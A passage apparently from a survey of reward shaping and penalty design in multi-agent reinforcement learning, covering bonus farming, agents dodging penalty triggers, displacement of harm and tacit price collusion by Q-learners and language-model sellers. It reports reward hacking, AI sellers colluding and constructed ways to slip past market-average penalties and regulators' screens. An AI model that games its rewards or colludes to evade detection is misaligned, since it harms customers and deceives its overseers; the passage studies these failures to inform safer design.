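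Finite episodes need a further correction. If an episode ends after H steps, the term γ^H·Φ(s_H) remains, so agents can gain by finishing in a high-potential state. If the two robots are together at the end of a 100-step episode, each keeps 5·0.99^100 ≈ 1.83, while a delivery on the last step is worth only about 0.37. Devlin's solution moves the agents to a final state with a potential of 0, which cancels the remaining bonus. Without this correction, the bonus left after 1,000 steps is negligible at a discount factor of 0.99 but about 1.84 at 0.999.

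Some designers want the potential to depend on actions as well as states. Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran (2021), in *Shaping Advice in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use potentials that depend on what all the agents observe and do. The total shaping reward then depends on an agent's first action, which would bias the agent against actions with a high potential. One version of their method corrects this by adding the potential back when updating the policy. They prove that the resulting policies are locally optimal in the original game, but the proof assumes that each agent knows the others' actions and estimates values as a weighted sum of fixed features. Neural networks that learn their own features don't meet the second assumption.

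### Conditions and decay

Many designers use ordinary bonuses and restrict when agents can earn them. In the cooking game Overcooked, two agents prepare and deliver soup. *GARDEN* (Urgun, 2026) lists the game's standard rewards. The team gets 20 for each delivery, and an individual cook gets 3 for putting an ingredient in a pot, 3 for picking up a dish and 5 for picking up a cooked soup. The dish bonus applies only when a dish is needed.

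Without that condition, a cook could repeatedly pick up a dish and put it down, earning 3 points every two steps. In this constructed example, the cook would earn 600 points before discounting in a 400-step episode, as much as from 30 deliveries. In one of Urgun's kitchens, agents trained on the standard rewards made about nine deliveries per episode, worth 180 points. Even with the condition, the loop comes back if putting the dish on a counter makes the game count a dish as needed again.

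*TiZero* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2023) used a condition of this kind in simulated football. Every player on a team received 0.05 for a successful pass before a goal, compared with 1 for the goal itself. If only passes that lead to a goal count, passing without scoring earns nothing. Unless the number of counted passes is limited, a team could still add unnecessary passes before scoring, and 20 passes would be worth as much as the goal. *TiZero* also subtracted each team's rewards from the other team's, which gave opponents an extra reason to break up passing.

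Lin and colleagues' trained team averaged 19.2 successful passes and 3.42 goals per match and won 85% of its matches. Even if every pass had earned the bonus, passing would have contributed 0.96 per match, far less than the goals. This is some evidence against farming, although they did not report a test for it. They also rewarded possession with 0.0001 per step, which could add at most 0.3 over a 3,000-step match.

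Designers can also reduce a bonus during training. According to Urgun, the reference settings for Overcooked in JaxMARL, a software library for multi-agent learning, do this. In the constructed football example with a discount factor of 0.99, passing and attacking were equally good at a bonus of 0.029. If the bonus starts at 0.05 and falls steadily to zero, attacking becomes the better choice after about 42% of training. Agents that have almost stopped exploring by then may not discover this and may keep passing.

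A designer who fades out a potential-based term should either keep its weight fixed within each episode or treat the weight as part of the potential. Otherwise, the agent may gain a bonus at one weight and lose only part of it later at a lower weight.

### Choosing shaping terms by task reward

Another safeguard is to train agents with several candidate shaping terms and keep the one that produces the most task reward. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* uses a language model to write the candidates as short programs for Overcooked. The researchers were concerned that agents would hoard resources or concentrate on subtasks without helping the team, so they limited the size of each program's output and chose between programs solely by task reward.

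Selection by task reward will usually reject a bonus that agents farm instead of delivering soup, provided another candidate does better. Limiting the program's output is weaker protection, because agents can collect a small bonus repeatedly until the total is large. The winning program may still allow some farming. The researchers already calculate how much shaping reward each agent collects, so they could look for policies that collect a lot of it but make few deliveries.

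Urgun's GARDEN extends this approach to groups of related tasks. A language model examines the game's code and records of earlier training, writes shaping programs and tests drafts in trial runs. The program that raises task reward most, on average, across three development scenarios is then used unchanged to train new agents on two scenarios the model has not seen. In Overcooked, task reward on the new layouts was 58.2% and 52.5% higher than with standard shaping. In SMAX, a simulated combat game, the win rate rose from 27.3% to 96.1% in one new scenario and from 74.6% to 83.6% in the other.

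Urgun did not report a separate test for gaming. Because the agents were judged on deliveries and wins, the improvements make it unlikely that they farmed the shaping reward instead of doing the task, but some farming may have remained. Urgun also kept the standard Overcooked shaping at full strength throughout training, whereas the JaxMARL settings reduce it, so part of the improvement might disappear in a comparison with shaping that decays.

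One of the trial runs shows how task reward can expose a bad shaping term. Agents trained with an early draft of the shaping reward for SMAX won only 22 of 256 battles. The language model examined the fights and found that agents had missed chances to fire. It removed the penalties for individual deaths, kept a shared reward for preserving the team and revised several other terms. Agents trained with the new version won 238 of 256. The individual penalties may have made agents too cautious, but the model changed too many terms at once to be sure.

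### Gaming in ARMS

Abboud and Gal looked for gaming and found it. Their system, ARMS, trains a neural network to produce shaping rewards, which replace the original reward during training. The network learns from pairs of short recordings of an agent's behaviour to give a higher total to the recording that earned more of the original reward. They prove that, in an environment without randomness, the Nash equilibria stay the same if the new reward ranks all possible recordings exactly as the original does, for every agent and whatever fixed policies the others follow. In practice, the network only approximates this ranking from samples. The recordings last 16 steps, but agents in the main experiments receive their original reward only every 20 steps, so some recordings contain no original reward.

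One test of ARMS used a grid where agents travel to a series of goals without colliding. An agent earns 0.01 for each step onto a waypoint on its planned route, and the environment delivers the accumulated reward every 20 steps. With 16 agents and one of the two learning algorithms, the total original reward at the end of training was about 1,213 without shaping, 1,307 with a distance-based potential and 2,156 with ARMS.

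But the 16 agents trained with ARMS together reached only about 0.002 goals per step, or one goal every two 256-step episodes. They had learned to move back and forth, earning the waypoint reward on about half their steps. Over an episode, this would give an agent 1.28, compared with at most 2.56 for following its route without interruption. Abboud and Gal attribute this to a lack of exploration, because agents often blocked each other early in training, so the shaping network saw only a narrow range of behaviour and then reinforced it.

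Raising the setting that controls exploration from 0.023 to 0.35 increased the rate to 0.031 goals per step, or about eight per episode. With 32 agents, the rate rose from 0.010 to 0.118. Results varied widely between runs, and with the other learning algorithm, eight agents improved only from 0.003 to 0.005. At the higher setting, ARMS also reduced collisions on new maps, from 2.9 per step without shaping to 2.0 for 16 agents. Agents that make little progress may also have fewer chances to collide, so a lower collision rate alone doesn't prove better coordination.

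This farming was observed in training, but the loop was already in the waypoint reward. Abboud and Gal report the number of goals reached only for agents trained with ARMS, so it is unclear whether the others also farmed the waypoints. Adding a potential could not have removed the loop, because potential-based shaping preserves the incentives in the original reward, including any incentive to farm it. The designer would have to change the waypoint reward itself, for example by penalizing agents for moving away from the goal.

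### Penalties that need to change behaviour

All of these methods work best when the task reward already captures what the designer wants. Suppose two delivery robots share a corridor. Each earns 1 per trip if it drives fast and 0.8 if it drives slowly, whatever the other does. They sometimes crash when both drive fast, but the task reward doesn't count crashes, so the only equilibrium is for both to drive fast.

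A potential-based penalty for crashing would leave this equilibrium in place, since each robot would still gain 0.2 by driving fast. An ordinary penalty can remove the equilibrium if it takes more than 0.2 per trip from each robot on average when both drive fast, but then it isn't neutral. One robot then does better to slow down, while the other can keep driving fast. If the designer later reduces the penalty to zero, the slower robot again has a reason to drive fast, so the penalty has to stay. Selecting penalties by task reward would rule this one out from the start, because the robot that slows down gets 0.8 per trip instead of 1.

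## How do agents avoid triggering a penalty without changing their ways?

A penalty for crashing can make two delivery robots slow down only if the system detects their crashes. Every penalty has a trigger, the measured event or threshold that causes it, such as two robots coming within half a metre of each other. Training favours any behaviour that avoids the trigger, even if the harm continues or the agents abandon the task.

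Agents may all avoid the situation in which the penalty applies. Suppose each robot earns 1 for a trip through a corridor and loses 5 in a crash. Early in training, when both drive badly and crash on more than one trip in five, a trip loses more than it earns on average, so both may stop using the corridor. Either robot could then drive through safely because the other is gone, but a robot that no longer enters the corridor can't learn this. Urgun's combat agents may have learned something similar from the penalties for individual deaths.

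Agents may also stay just outside the range that triggers a penalty. If robots are penalised for passing within 50 centimetres of each other, those that pass at full speed with 51 centimetres between them avoid the penalty but are hardly safer than those that pass at 49. A designer who counts only violations would conclude that the problem was solved.

A single robot could learn either of these habits, but a group has two more options. Its members can divide a harmful total among themselves so that each stays under its own limit, or they can all change their behavior together so that a relative benchmark shifts with them.

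### Sharing out a harm and shifting a benchmark

In a constructed example of sharing, a factory's robots must dispose of 24 litres of dirty water every hour. A robot earns 1 for each litre it pours into a pond and nothing for each litre it carries to a treatment tank. The pond can absorb 12 litres an hour, and the designer subtracts 20 from the reward of any robot that pours in more than 10. A robot working alone earns 24 − 20 = 4 if it pours all the water into the pond and 10 if it stops at the limit and carries the rest to the tank, so the penalty protects the pond.

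Three robots can take 8 litres each, pour everything into the pond and earn 24 between them without being penalised. The pond then receives twice what it can absorb, although neither the penalty nor the amount of water has changed. The robots can do this without communicating. Each only has to leave some of the water to the others, and each has a reason to, because an 11th litre would bring it a penalty of 20.

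Relative benchmarks appeal to designers who don't know the right absolute level. Suppose three robots earn more by driving faster, and the designer penalises each one for driving faster than the fleet's average. With speeds v in metres per second and v̄ for the average, robot i receives

0.3·v_i − 0.6·max(v_i − v̄, 0)

If all three robots drive at 1 and one speeds up to 2, it earns an extra 0.3. The average rises to 1.33, so the robot is 0.67 above it and receives a penalty of 0.6·0.67 = 0.4. It ends up worse off. If all three speed up to 2, each earns the extra 0.3 and none is penalized. A robot that then slows down alone only loses reward. Every shared speed is therefore an equilibrium, so the penalty can keep a slow fleet slow but gives a fast fleet no reason to slow down.

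### The offside trap

A project in Google Research Football, the simulated game that Song and colleagues also used, produced an unusual case of avoidance. Its developers trained one neural network by having it control both teams and play against itself, with 11 outputs, one for each player in a team. Under the offside rule, roughly, a team loses the ball if it passes to a player who is in the opponents' half and beyond almost all of their defenders.

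The network learned to use the offside rule against its opponent. Its players ran towards the other end of the pitch, which left opposing players offside. In the extreme case, both teams did this at once, and any attempt to pass resulted in an offside. The developers named this formation the "phalanx".

The formation also made winning the ball risky, because the team that won it had players far upfield and an offside often followed. Players became reluctant to touch the ball, and sometimes failed to intercept it in the opponents' half even when this might have led to a goal.

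The developers observed the runs upfield and the reluctance in recorded matches but did not report how often either occurred. They interpreted this behavior to mean that the network had come to treat touching the ball as a bad move because offsides so often followed. They suggested that its short memory contributed, since it received only the last four frames of the game and could not tell whether a player had been offside when the pass was made. Training a network with a longer memory, or without the offside rule, would have tested this explanation. The developers also expected more training and a better algorithm to replace the strategy with a more refined one.

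This case is indirect evidence about shaping penalties, because offside is a rule of the game that costs a team possession, and the developers did not add it to the reward as a shaping term. One network also controlled all the players, so the case doesn't show separate learners coordinating. It does show a whole team giving up playing the ball, a basic part of its task, apparently to avoid the offside calls that tended to follow.

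### Sellers that learn to match prices

To shift a relative benchmark, separate agents have to arrive at matching behaviour without an agreement. Economists have studied this kind of tacit coordination most closely in pricing. In their usual model, several sellers of similar products set prices at the same time in each period. If they set prices only once, each would have a reason to undercut the others, and the Nash equilibrium would be a fairly low, competitive price. They would all earn more at the monopoly price, which a single owner of all the firms would choose. Tacit collusion means that sellers keep prices above the competitive level without making an agreement or exchanging messages.

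*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) points out that antitrust policy typically targets explicit agreements between competitors. Sellers that merely learn to match each other never make such an agreement, so they avoid the usual trigger for a legal penalty. They aren't gaming a shaping term, because profit is their entire reward.

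Their experiment is the classic demonstration that simple learning programs can do this. Two sellers each used Q-learning to choose among 15 prices. A seller kept an estimate of the value of each price for each of the 225 pairs of prices that the two might have charged in the previous period. After each period it updated the estimate it had just used:

new estimate = 0.85·(old estimate) + 0.15·(profit + 0.95·(best estimate for the next period))

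At first the sellers chose prices at random, then increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate. A session ended when neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods, which usually took several hundred thousand periods or more.

With a production cost of 1, the competitive price in this market is about 1.47, which earns each seller about 0.22 per period. The monopoly price is about 1.92, which earns each seller about 0.34. Calvano and colleagues measured collusion as the share of this profit gap that the sellers captured, so 0 means competitive profit and 1 means monopoly profit. The average over 1,000 sessions was 0.85. It fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

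The sellers coordinated closely but not always exactly. They settled on the same price in only 28% of sessions. In another 37%, each seller held a different constant price, and in the rest their prices moved in cycles, mostly of two periods. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price, the other usually did too, and both then returned to their old prices. Researchers dispute whether such prices always depend on punishment. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) shows that simpler learners can collude merely because their estimates become linked.

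Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) later strengthened this result in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They proved that a Q-learner playing against a copy of itself can learn to cooperate in a two-action version of the same conflict if its initial estimates are optimistic enough. They also cite evidence from German petrol stations, where machine-learning pricing tools raised profit margins only when several competitors used them.

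### Language models as sellers

Training for hundreds of thousands of periods would take far too long for a real shop. Language models don't need it because they already have general knowledge of markets. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 sellers in the same kind of market for 300 periods. Each seller received the recent history of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in the previous period. It was instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation.

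The sellers quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the prompt's wording affected how high they went. When the prompt repeated that the seller should not undermine profitability, total profits came close to the monopoly level. When it said that a lower price usually sells more, prices were markedly lower, though still above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues also rewound finished runs and replaced a seller's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised prices substantially, so the written plans had some influence on the sellers' choices. In an August 2026 revision, the researchers report that their findings also hold for GPT-5.2.

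Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, extended the test to markets with four sellers, using the cheapest models from four companies with their reasoning settings at the minimum. Each market ran for 200 periods and each combination of models had 20 runs. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. The results for markets in which all four sellers ran the same model were:

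| Model | Average collusion score | Average price | Runs that settled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |

The score is the same measure of profit that Calvano and colleagues used, and it can be low even when prices are high. The sellers in the GPT row earned less than they would have in competition because most of their prices drifted so high that customers left the market.

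Most of the runs that settled did so within about 30 periods, and the four sellers then typically charged the same price to the cent. Their prices matched much more closely than those of the Q-learning sellers, partly because copies of a model start out alike. Every Gemini seller in every run opened at exactly 3.00, and every Claude seller at exactly 2.50. Four of the 20 Gemini markets settled at 3.00, far above the monopoly price, and each seller there earned less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, the sellers described this outcome as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

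Sellers can match prices even when they run different models. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers had the highest average score, 0.92. But matching still depends on who the other seller is. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that pairing a language model with a Q-learning seller prevented collusion.

### A penalty tied to the market average

None of these sellers faced a penalty for high prices. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets*, added one to a market with two competing platforms, each of which charges one price to buyers and another to sellers, as an online marketplace might. Both platforms used Q-learning. The penalty applied whenever a platform's price exceeded the average of the two platforms' prices:

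F_i = −ρ·[max(p_b − p̄_b, 0) + max(p_s − p̄_s, 0)]

Here p_b and p_s are platform i's prices for buyers and sellers, p̄_b and p̄_s are the market averages, and ρ is the weight of the penalty.

Chica and colleagues tested the penalty in two versions of the market with strong network effects, where users value a platform more when more people have joined it. In one version, users benefited from others on their own side of the market, and in the other, from users on the opposite side. Without the penalty, the collusion score was above 0.7 in both. The score fell sharply as ρ rose, reaching 0.3 at a ρ of about 0.2 in one version and 0.3 in the other. Platforms score about the same without network effects or a penalty. At higher values of ρ, the score fell further towards zero and in extreme cases became negative.

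The platforms could not set prices far above the fully collusive level, so the low scores are unlikely to hide the kind of overpricing Lee found. The penalty worked in training.

The platforms still have an obvious way to avoid the penalty. If both charge the same high prices, the averages are equally high and neither platform pays anything. Chica and colleagues don't mention this possibility when they discuss the penalty. A constructed example can show why learning agents might miss it. The example puts the same penalty, with ρ = 0.3, into Calvano and colleagues' simpler market. With two sellers, the one with the higher price is above the average by half the difference between their prices.

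| Own price | Rival's price | Own profit | Own penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 1.60 | 1.47 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 1.66 | 1.92 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.41 |
| 1.92 | 1.66 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

Equal high prices don't trigger the penalty, so two sellers at the monopoly price each keep the full profit of 0.34. But the penalty makes those prices harder to reach. A seller that raises its price first from the competitive level already loses a little profit without the penalty, which more than doubles the loss. If one seller undercuts the other at the monopoly price, the seller that kept its price high pays the penalty, while the undercutter gains from the move and pays nothing.

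The penalty also biases the sellers' estimates early in training, when prices are still random. A seller that charges the highest price against a rival choosing uniformly among the 15 prices incurs an average penalty of 0.04, while a seller that charges the lowest price incurs none. Both sellers therefore lower their estimates of high prices before they can learn that there is no penalty when both charge the same high price.

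The penalty creates new equilibria at low prices. In a single period without it, two sellers that both charge 1.40 would each gain by raising their price. With it, the first to raise its price loses 0.15 for every unit of price above its rival's, which is more than it would gain. Any shared price from about 1.33 to 1.47 is therefore an equilibrium of the one-period game. At 1.33 each seller earns only 0.16, well below the competitive 0.22. If something similar happens in Chica and colleagues' market, it would explain why their collusion score can fall below zero.

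No shared price above 1.47 is an equilibrium of the one-period game, with or without the penalty, because a seller can always profit by undercutting. Only concern for future profits can keep prices higher. If undercutting the monopoly price leads to competitive prices in every later period, a seller that undercuts gains about 0.07 immediately and loses about 0.11 in each period after that, so it does better to keep the high price if its discount factor is above roughly 0.4. The penalty doesn't change this calculation, because neither the undercutter nor two sellers at the same price ever pay it. Sellers patient enough to maintain a high price without the penalty could therefore also maintain it with the penalty, provided they reached that price in the first place.

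In most of Chica and colleagues' experiments, the platforms gave little weight to future rewards, with a discount factor of only 0.05. In the simpler market, threats could not sustain high prices at that discount factor. The platforms still charged high prices before the researchers added the penalty, which the researchers regard as tacit collusion, but those prices may have been fragile. It is therefore unclear whether the penalty would work on more patient learners, or on learners that already charge equal high prices when it begins. Training a pair without the penalty until they collude and then switching it on would help to settle this.

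Language-model sellers seem better placed to avoid the penalty. The four Gemini markets that settled at 3.00 would have paid nothing from then on under a market-average penalty, although their prices were about 50% above the monopoly level. In mixed markets, the penalty would fall mainly on the leader, Gemini, because Lee found that its partners tended to price a few cents below it. If two Gemini sellers charged 4 cents more than the other two, they would be 2 cents above the average and, at ρ = 0.3, would each pay 0.006 per period, compared with a monopoly profit of 0.20. These calculations use prices that the models chose without a penalty. A penalty might deepen the early fall from their high opening prices, because each seller that was slow to follow a cut would pay for the delay.

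### Fines, damages and detection

A penalty tied to a fixed benchmark has no such loophole, because sellers can't move the benchmark by raising their prices together. They can still choose how far above it to go, and the form of the penalty affects that choice. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) summarises a 2005 model by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which a human cartel sets prices over time while risking detection. In that model, a fixed fine doesn't affect the price at which the cartel eventually settles, but damages that grow with the overcharge lower that price, and lower it more when detection is more likely.

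As a simplified example, suppose that two sellers in Calvano and colleagues' market collude openly and face the same risk of detection at every price. A fixed fine then reduces their expected profit by the same amount whatever they charge, so their best price remains 1.92 unless the fine is so large that collusion is no longer profitable. If they instead expect to pay damages equal to 30% of their overcharge, a lower price reduces the damages. Their best price then falls to about 1.87, which still leaves most of the overcharge.

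Garra tested damages of this type on pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers. A simulated regulator calculated a probability of detection from how far the average price was above the competitive level, multiplied it by each seller's accumulated overcharge, and subtracted the result from the seller's profit. Under the prompt that had produced the highest prices for Fish and colleagues, the average price fell from 1.73 without the regulator to 1.51 with it, close to the competitive price of 1.47. The number of runs that ended above the competitive price fell from all seven to three of seven.

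Those runs provide little evidence about evasion. The sellers did not know that a regulator existed and saw only their reduced profits, so they had no opportunity to look for behaviour that the regulator would miss. Garra found no clear sign in their written plans that they had recognised a penalty. The regulator also knew the exact competitive price, which a designer can calculate in a simulation but would have to estimate in a real market.

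Human firms have had more time than learning agents to find ways around enforcement. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a case in which the European Commission found that container shipping companies were signalling future price rises through public announcements. This meant they could coordinate without meeting in secret. The Commission did not fine them, but made them stop publishing non-binding price intentions.

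Idowu and colleagues also describe statistical screens that regulators use to find suspicious patterns. In electricity markets, they look for signs such as price compression, where prices are unusually close together. Sellers that charge identical prices to escape a market-average penalty would stand out on such a screen.

Sellers could escape a crude screen with little loss of profit. In a constructed example set in Calvano and colleagues' market, two sellers take turns charging 1.90 and 1.95 instead of both charging 1.925. Their prices then differ in every period, but their joint profit falls by only about 0.1%. The market-average penalty, at ρ = 0.3, would reduce it by about another 1%. Some of the original Q-learning sellers already moved in two-period cycles with no screen to avoid, so simple learners can produce a pattern like this. No one has tested whether they would find it in response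 to a screen.

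## Where does the harm go when a penalty measures only part of it?

The three factory robots split 24 litres of dirty water among themselves and poured it into the pond in portions too small to trigger the penalty. Suppose the designer now penalises every litre that enters the pond. Splitting the water no longer avoids the penalty, but the robots may start using a storm drain that no sensor covers. The pond would then stay clean while the dirty water does damage elsewhere. This is displacement, the movement of harm from behaviour a penalty measures to behaviour it does not.

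When agents avoid a penalty's trigger, they continue the harmful act undetected, so a more sensitive trigger can catch it. Displacement is different because the agents do less of the measured act and the harm moves elsewhere. Even a perfect sensor at the measured site would detect no problem.

Harm can move to another kind of act, as when agents that lose points for attacking each other turn to false reports. It can move to another victim, as when robots that lose points for hitting each other swerve towards human workers. It can also move to another place or time, as when agents that lose points for pollution detected in a pond dump waste in a storm drain, or in the pond at night if the sensor works only by day.

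### Why pressure on one act encourages another

In economics, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer who wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure some of them better than others. The worker divides effort t = (t₁, …, tₙ) among the tasks at a personal cost C(t). The employer sees only noisy signals x of that effort and pays a wage of α·x + β, where β is fixed and α sets the pay for each signal.

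In the version Holmstrom and Milgrom study most closely, the worker's cost of effort depends only on total effort, so the worker gains by moving effort from tasks that pay little to tasks that pay more. If the employer raises the pay for one task, the worker puts less effort into the others, even though their pay hasn't changed. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and teaching writing, and factory workers on piece rates may produce more goods of lower quality or neglect their machines. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that incentives for one task should be weaker when competing tasks are harder to measure, and that a fixed wage is sometimes best.

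*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) says that designing rewards for AI systems is closely related to this problem. A penalty works like a pay cut for one harmful act, so it makes any substitute for that act more attractive. But if two harmful acts often occur together, a penalty on one can reduce both. For example, a robot that slows down to avoid crashes may also drop fewer parcels.

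In a constructed example with substitutes, a delivery robot can save time by crossing a lawn or by driving on the pavement. Cameras count the lawn crossings, but nothing counts the pavement trips. If the robot makes a lawn crossings and b pavement trips per day, it receives

12(a + b) − ½a² − ½b² − ½ab − p·a

where p is the penalty per crossing. The squared terms mean that each further shortcut of the same kind saves less time. The ab term means that each kind of shortcut makes the other less useful. For any number of crossings, the robot's best number of pavement trips is b = 12 − a/2, so it makes one more pavement trip for every two crossings it gives up. Suppose a crossing does 1 unit of harm and a pavement trip does 3.

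| Penalty per crossing | Lawn crossings | Pavement trips | Measured harm | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 34 |
| 6 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 36 |

The measured harm disappears, but the total harm rises by an eighth. Raising the penalty above 6 has no further effect because the robot has already stopped crossing.

Displacement doesn't always make a penalty counterproductive. If a pavement trip did only 1 unit of harm, the same penalty would reduce the total from 16 to 12. The penalty would break even at 2 units per trip, because the robot replaces two crossings with one pavement trip. A designer needs to know how many unmeasured acts replace each measured one, and how much harm each kind of act does.

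In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a robot that optimises an incomplete objective as far as it can. A person cares about several attributes of the world, but the robot's objective includes only some of them. The person wants more of every attribute, but limited resources mean that at some point more of one requires less of another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could reduce that attribute further and use the resources to improve one in its objective.

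A second theorem covers cases where gains in some attributes can't make up for an unlimited loss in another. In these cases, the person's overall utility eventually falls below any given level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system's objective includes only revenue and engagement, which start at 1 each, while diversity and well-being start at 7 each and can't fall below 0. The total starts at 16 and rises to 20 when all four attributes reach 5. If the system continues until diversity and well-being are at 0, revenue and engagement end at about 7.1 each, and the total falls to 14.1. Early results can therefore look good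 even to a designer who measures all four attributes.

A new penalty adds one attribute to the objective and leaves the other omitted attributes unprotected. But the theorems assume that the robot can always trade an omitted attribute for an included one and that it finds the best way to do so. In practice, such a trade may not exist, or a learner may not find it.

### Passing the harm to others

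A robot in a group can avoid a penalty by leaving the harmful act to another robot. In a constructed example, two delivery robots from different companies work as a team. Each receives 3 for every parcel that either of them delivers by pavement and 2 for every parcel that goes by road. The designer subtracts 2 from the first robot's reward whenever it uses the pavement, but has no control over the second robot's reward. A designer who tested the first robot alone would see it choose the road, which earns it 2 instead of 1, and conclude that the penalty worked. In the team, the first robot can earn 3 by handing the parcel to the second, which uses the pavement. All the parcels then go by pavement and neither robot is penalised.

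Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend that an employer give the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker and the rest to another, so that strong incentives for the first don't distort the work of the second. The robots also divide the work, but they leave the harmful trips to whichever of them has no penalty.

The harm can also fall on the agents themselves. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) trained 12 independent learners in an early version of Harvest, the game in which apples stop growing back if agents eat too many. The agents were rewarded only for eating apples. They could also fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps, but this did not directly change any agent's reward.

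For about 900 episodes, apples stayed plentiful and the agents gradually stopped using the beam. Then they became so efficient at finding apples that they stripped the orchard about halfway through each episode. At the lowest point, they collected less than half as many apples as at the start of training, when they moved at random. The harvest began to recover around episode 1,500 and eventually rose slightly above its original level.

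The agents had learned to knock each other out of the game with the beam, which left fewer of them eating at any one time. They had not learned restraint, and when the researchers disabled the beam, they often exhausted the apples before the end of an episode. In another experiment, only one of the 12 agents could use the beam. That agent kept the others out of a small territory, harvested there sustainably and collected more apples than they did. The others generally depleted the rest of the map.

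The excluded agents were harmed, but a designer who looked only at the size of the harvest, or how long it lasted, would have thought the group had solved its problem. The experiment had no shaping penalty, so it shows that learners can restore a shared resource in a way that harms rivals, but not that a penalty on overharvesting would lead them to do so.

Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, added a shaping term to Harvest. At every step, each of ten agents received its reputation, a number between −1 and 1, as reward, in addition to 1 for each apple it ate. An agent with the worst possible reputation therefore lost as much reward per step as it gained from eating one apple. An agent's reputation fell if others saw it eat one of the last two apples in view, found it nearby when no apples were left, or saw it fire at an agent with a good reputation. The term did not penalize firing at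 an agent with a bad reputation.

The term raised the average return from about 50 apples to more than 110, and agents spent less time out of the game. When all the agents shared their opinions of each other, the harvest was the largest, but apples were distributed less equally than without reputations. Wu and Silva suggest that an agent with a bad reputation became a target for the whole group and struggled to recover. The beam hit agents with bad reputations most consistently in this version, which fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. If they are right, some of the harm moved to the agents that the rules allowed others to attack.

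Two agents can also team up against a third. *Winning at Any Cost* (Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues, 2021) studied this with a three-player version of rock-paper-scissors. A player that beats both of the others earns 2, and the others lose 1 each. If two players beat the third with the same move, they earn 0.5 each and the third loses 1. In all other outcomes, every player earns 0. If two players always choose different moves, the third can never earn 2, and it loses an average of about 0.17 per game if it chooses at random.

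The researchers chose the colluding pair in advance and helped it in one of two ways. In one version, one member of the pair knew its partner's move before choosing its own. In the other, the researchers rewarded both members according to how badly the third player did. In both versions, the pair gained an advantage after about five episodes of 300 games each, but mostly lost it after 40 to 45 episodes.

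The version with the altered reward is weak evidence of displacement because it rewarded the pair directly for harming the third player. The version with the message is stronger evidence that agents can learn to gain by harming an outsider. But the researchers still chose the colluders and the victim, and no penalty gave the pair a reason to collude.

### Dividing a market

The pricing experiments looked for sellers that raise their prices together. Sellers can also harm customers by dividing a market, so that each has one product to itself. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, tested for this in pairs of firms, with each pair run by copies of one of six language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

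In each of 50 rounds, two firms each decided how much of two products to make. The price of each product was 100 − Q/2, where Q was the total amount of that product the firms made. One firm could make the first product for 40 per unit and the second for 50, and the other firm had the opposite costs. The firms saw the results of the last 15 rounds and kept notes, but they couldn't communicate. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit.

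In a representative run with GPT-4.1, each product ended up with a single producer, and firms that left a market never returned. Consumer surplus, the difference between what customers were willing to pay and what they paid, was about 73% of its competitive level. The costs and the price formula imply that complete collusion would have reduced it to 67%.

The same formula shows why staying out can be profitable. Each firm earns about 1,444 per round under competition and 1,800 if it is the only producer of its cheaper product. A firm that returned to the other product could earn an extra 200 in the first round. But if competition then resumed, it would earn about 356 less in every later round than it did as the only producer.

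Part of this division may be efficient, because each firm can specialise in what it makes more cheaply. Many of the models divided the market, but only a few restricted output enough to hurt customers. But the cost difference can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 firms also colluded in a run where the two costs were 49 and 50. *Institutional AI* (2026) has since extended this market to test ways of governing such agents.

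None of the firms faced a penalty, so this is a related setting too. It suggests another way to avoid the market-average penalty that Chica and colleagues tested, which applies when a seller's price is above the average. If a firm is the only seller of a product, its own price is the average. Two firms that divided the products between them could therefore each charge a monopoly price without incurring the penalty. A penalty on matching prices wouldn't apply to them either, because they would no longer sell the same product.

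### Moving it to another time

If a charge depends on what an agent does in each period, the agent may gain by changing when it acts. *The AI Economist* (2020) reports an example from a simulated economy in which four agents gather materials, trade and build houses. The tax system takes part of each agent's income in each of ten periods and divides the revenue equally among the agents. The agents learned to alternate between high and low incomes, which reduced their average tax rate.

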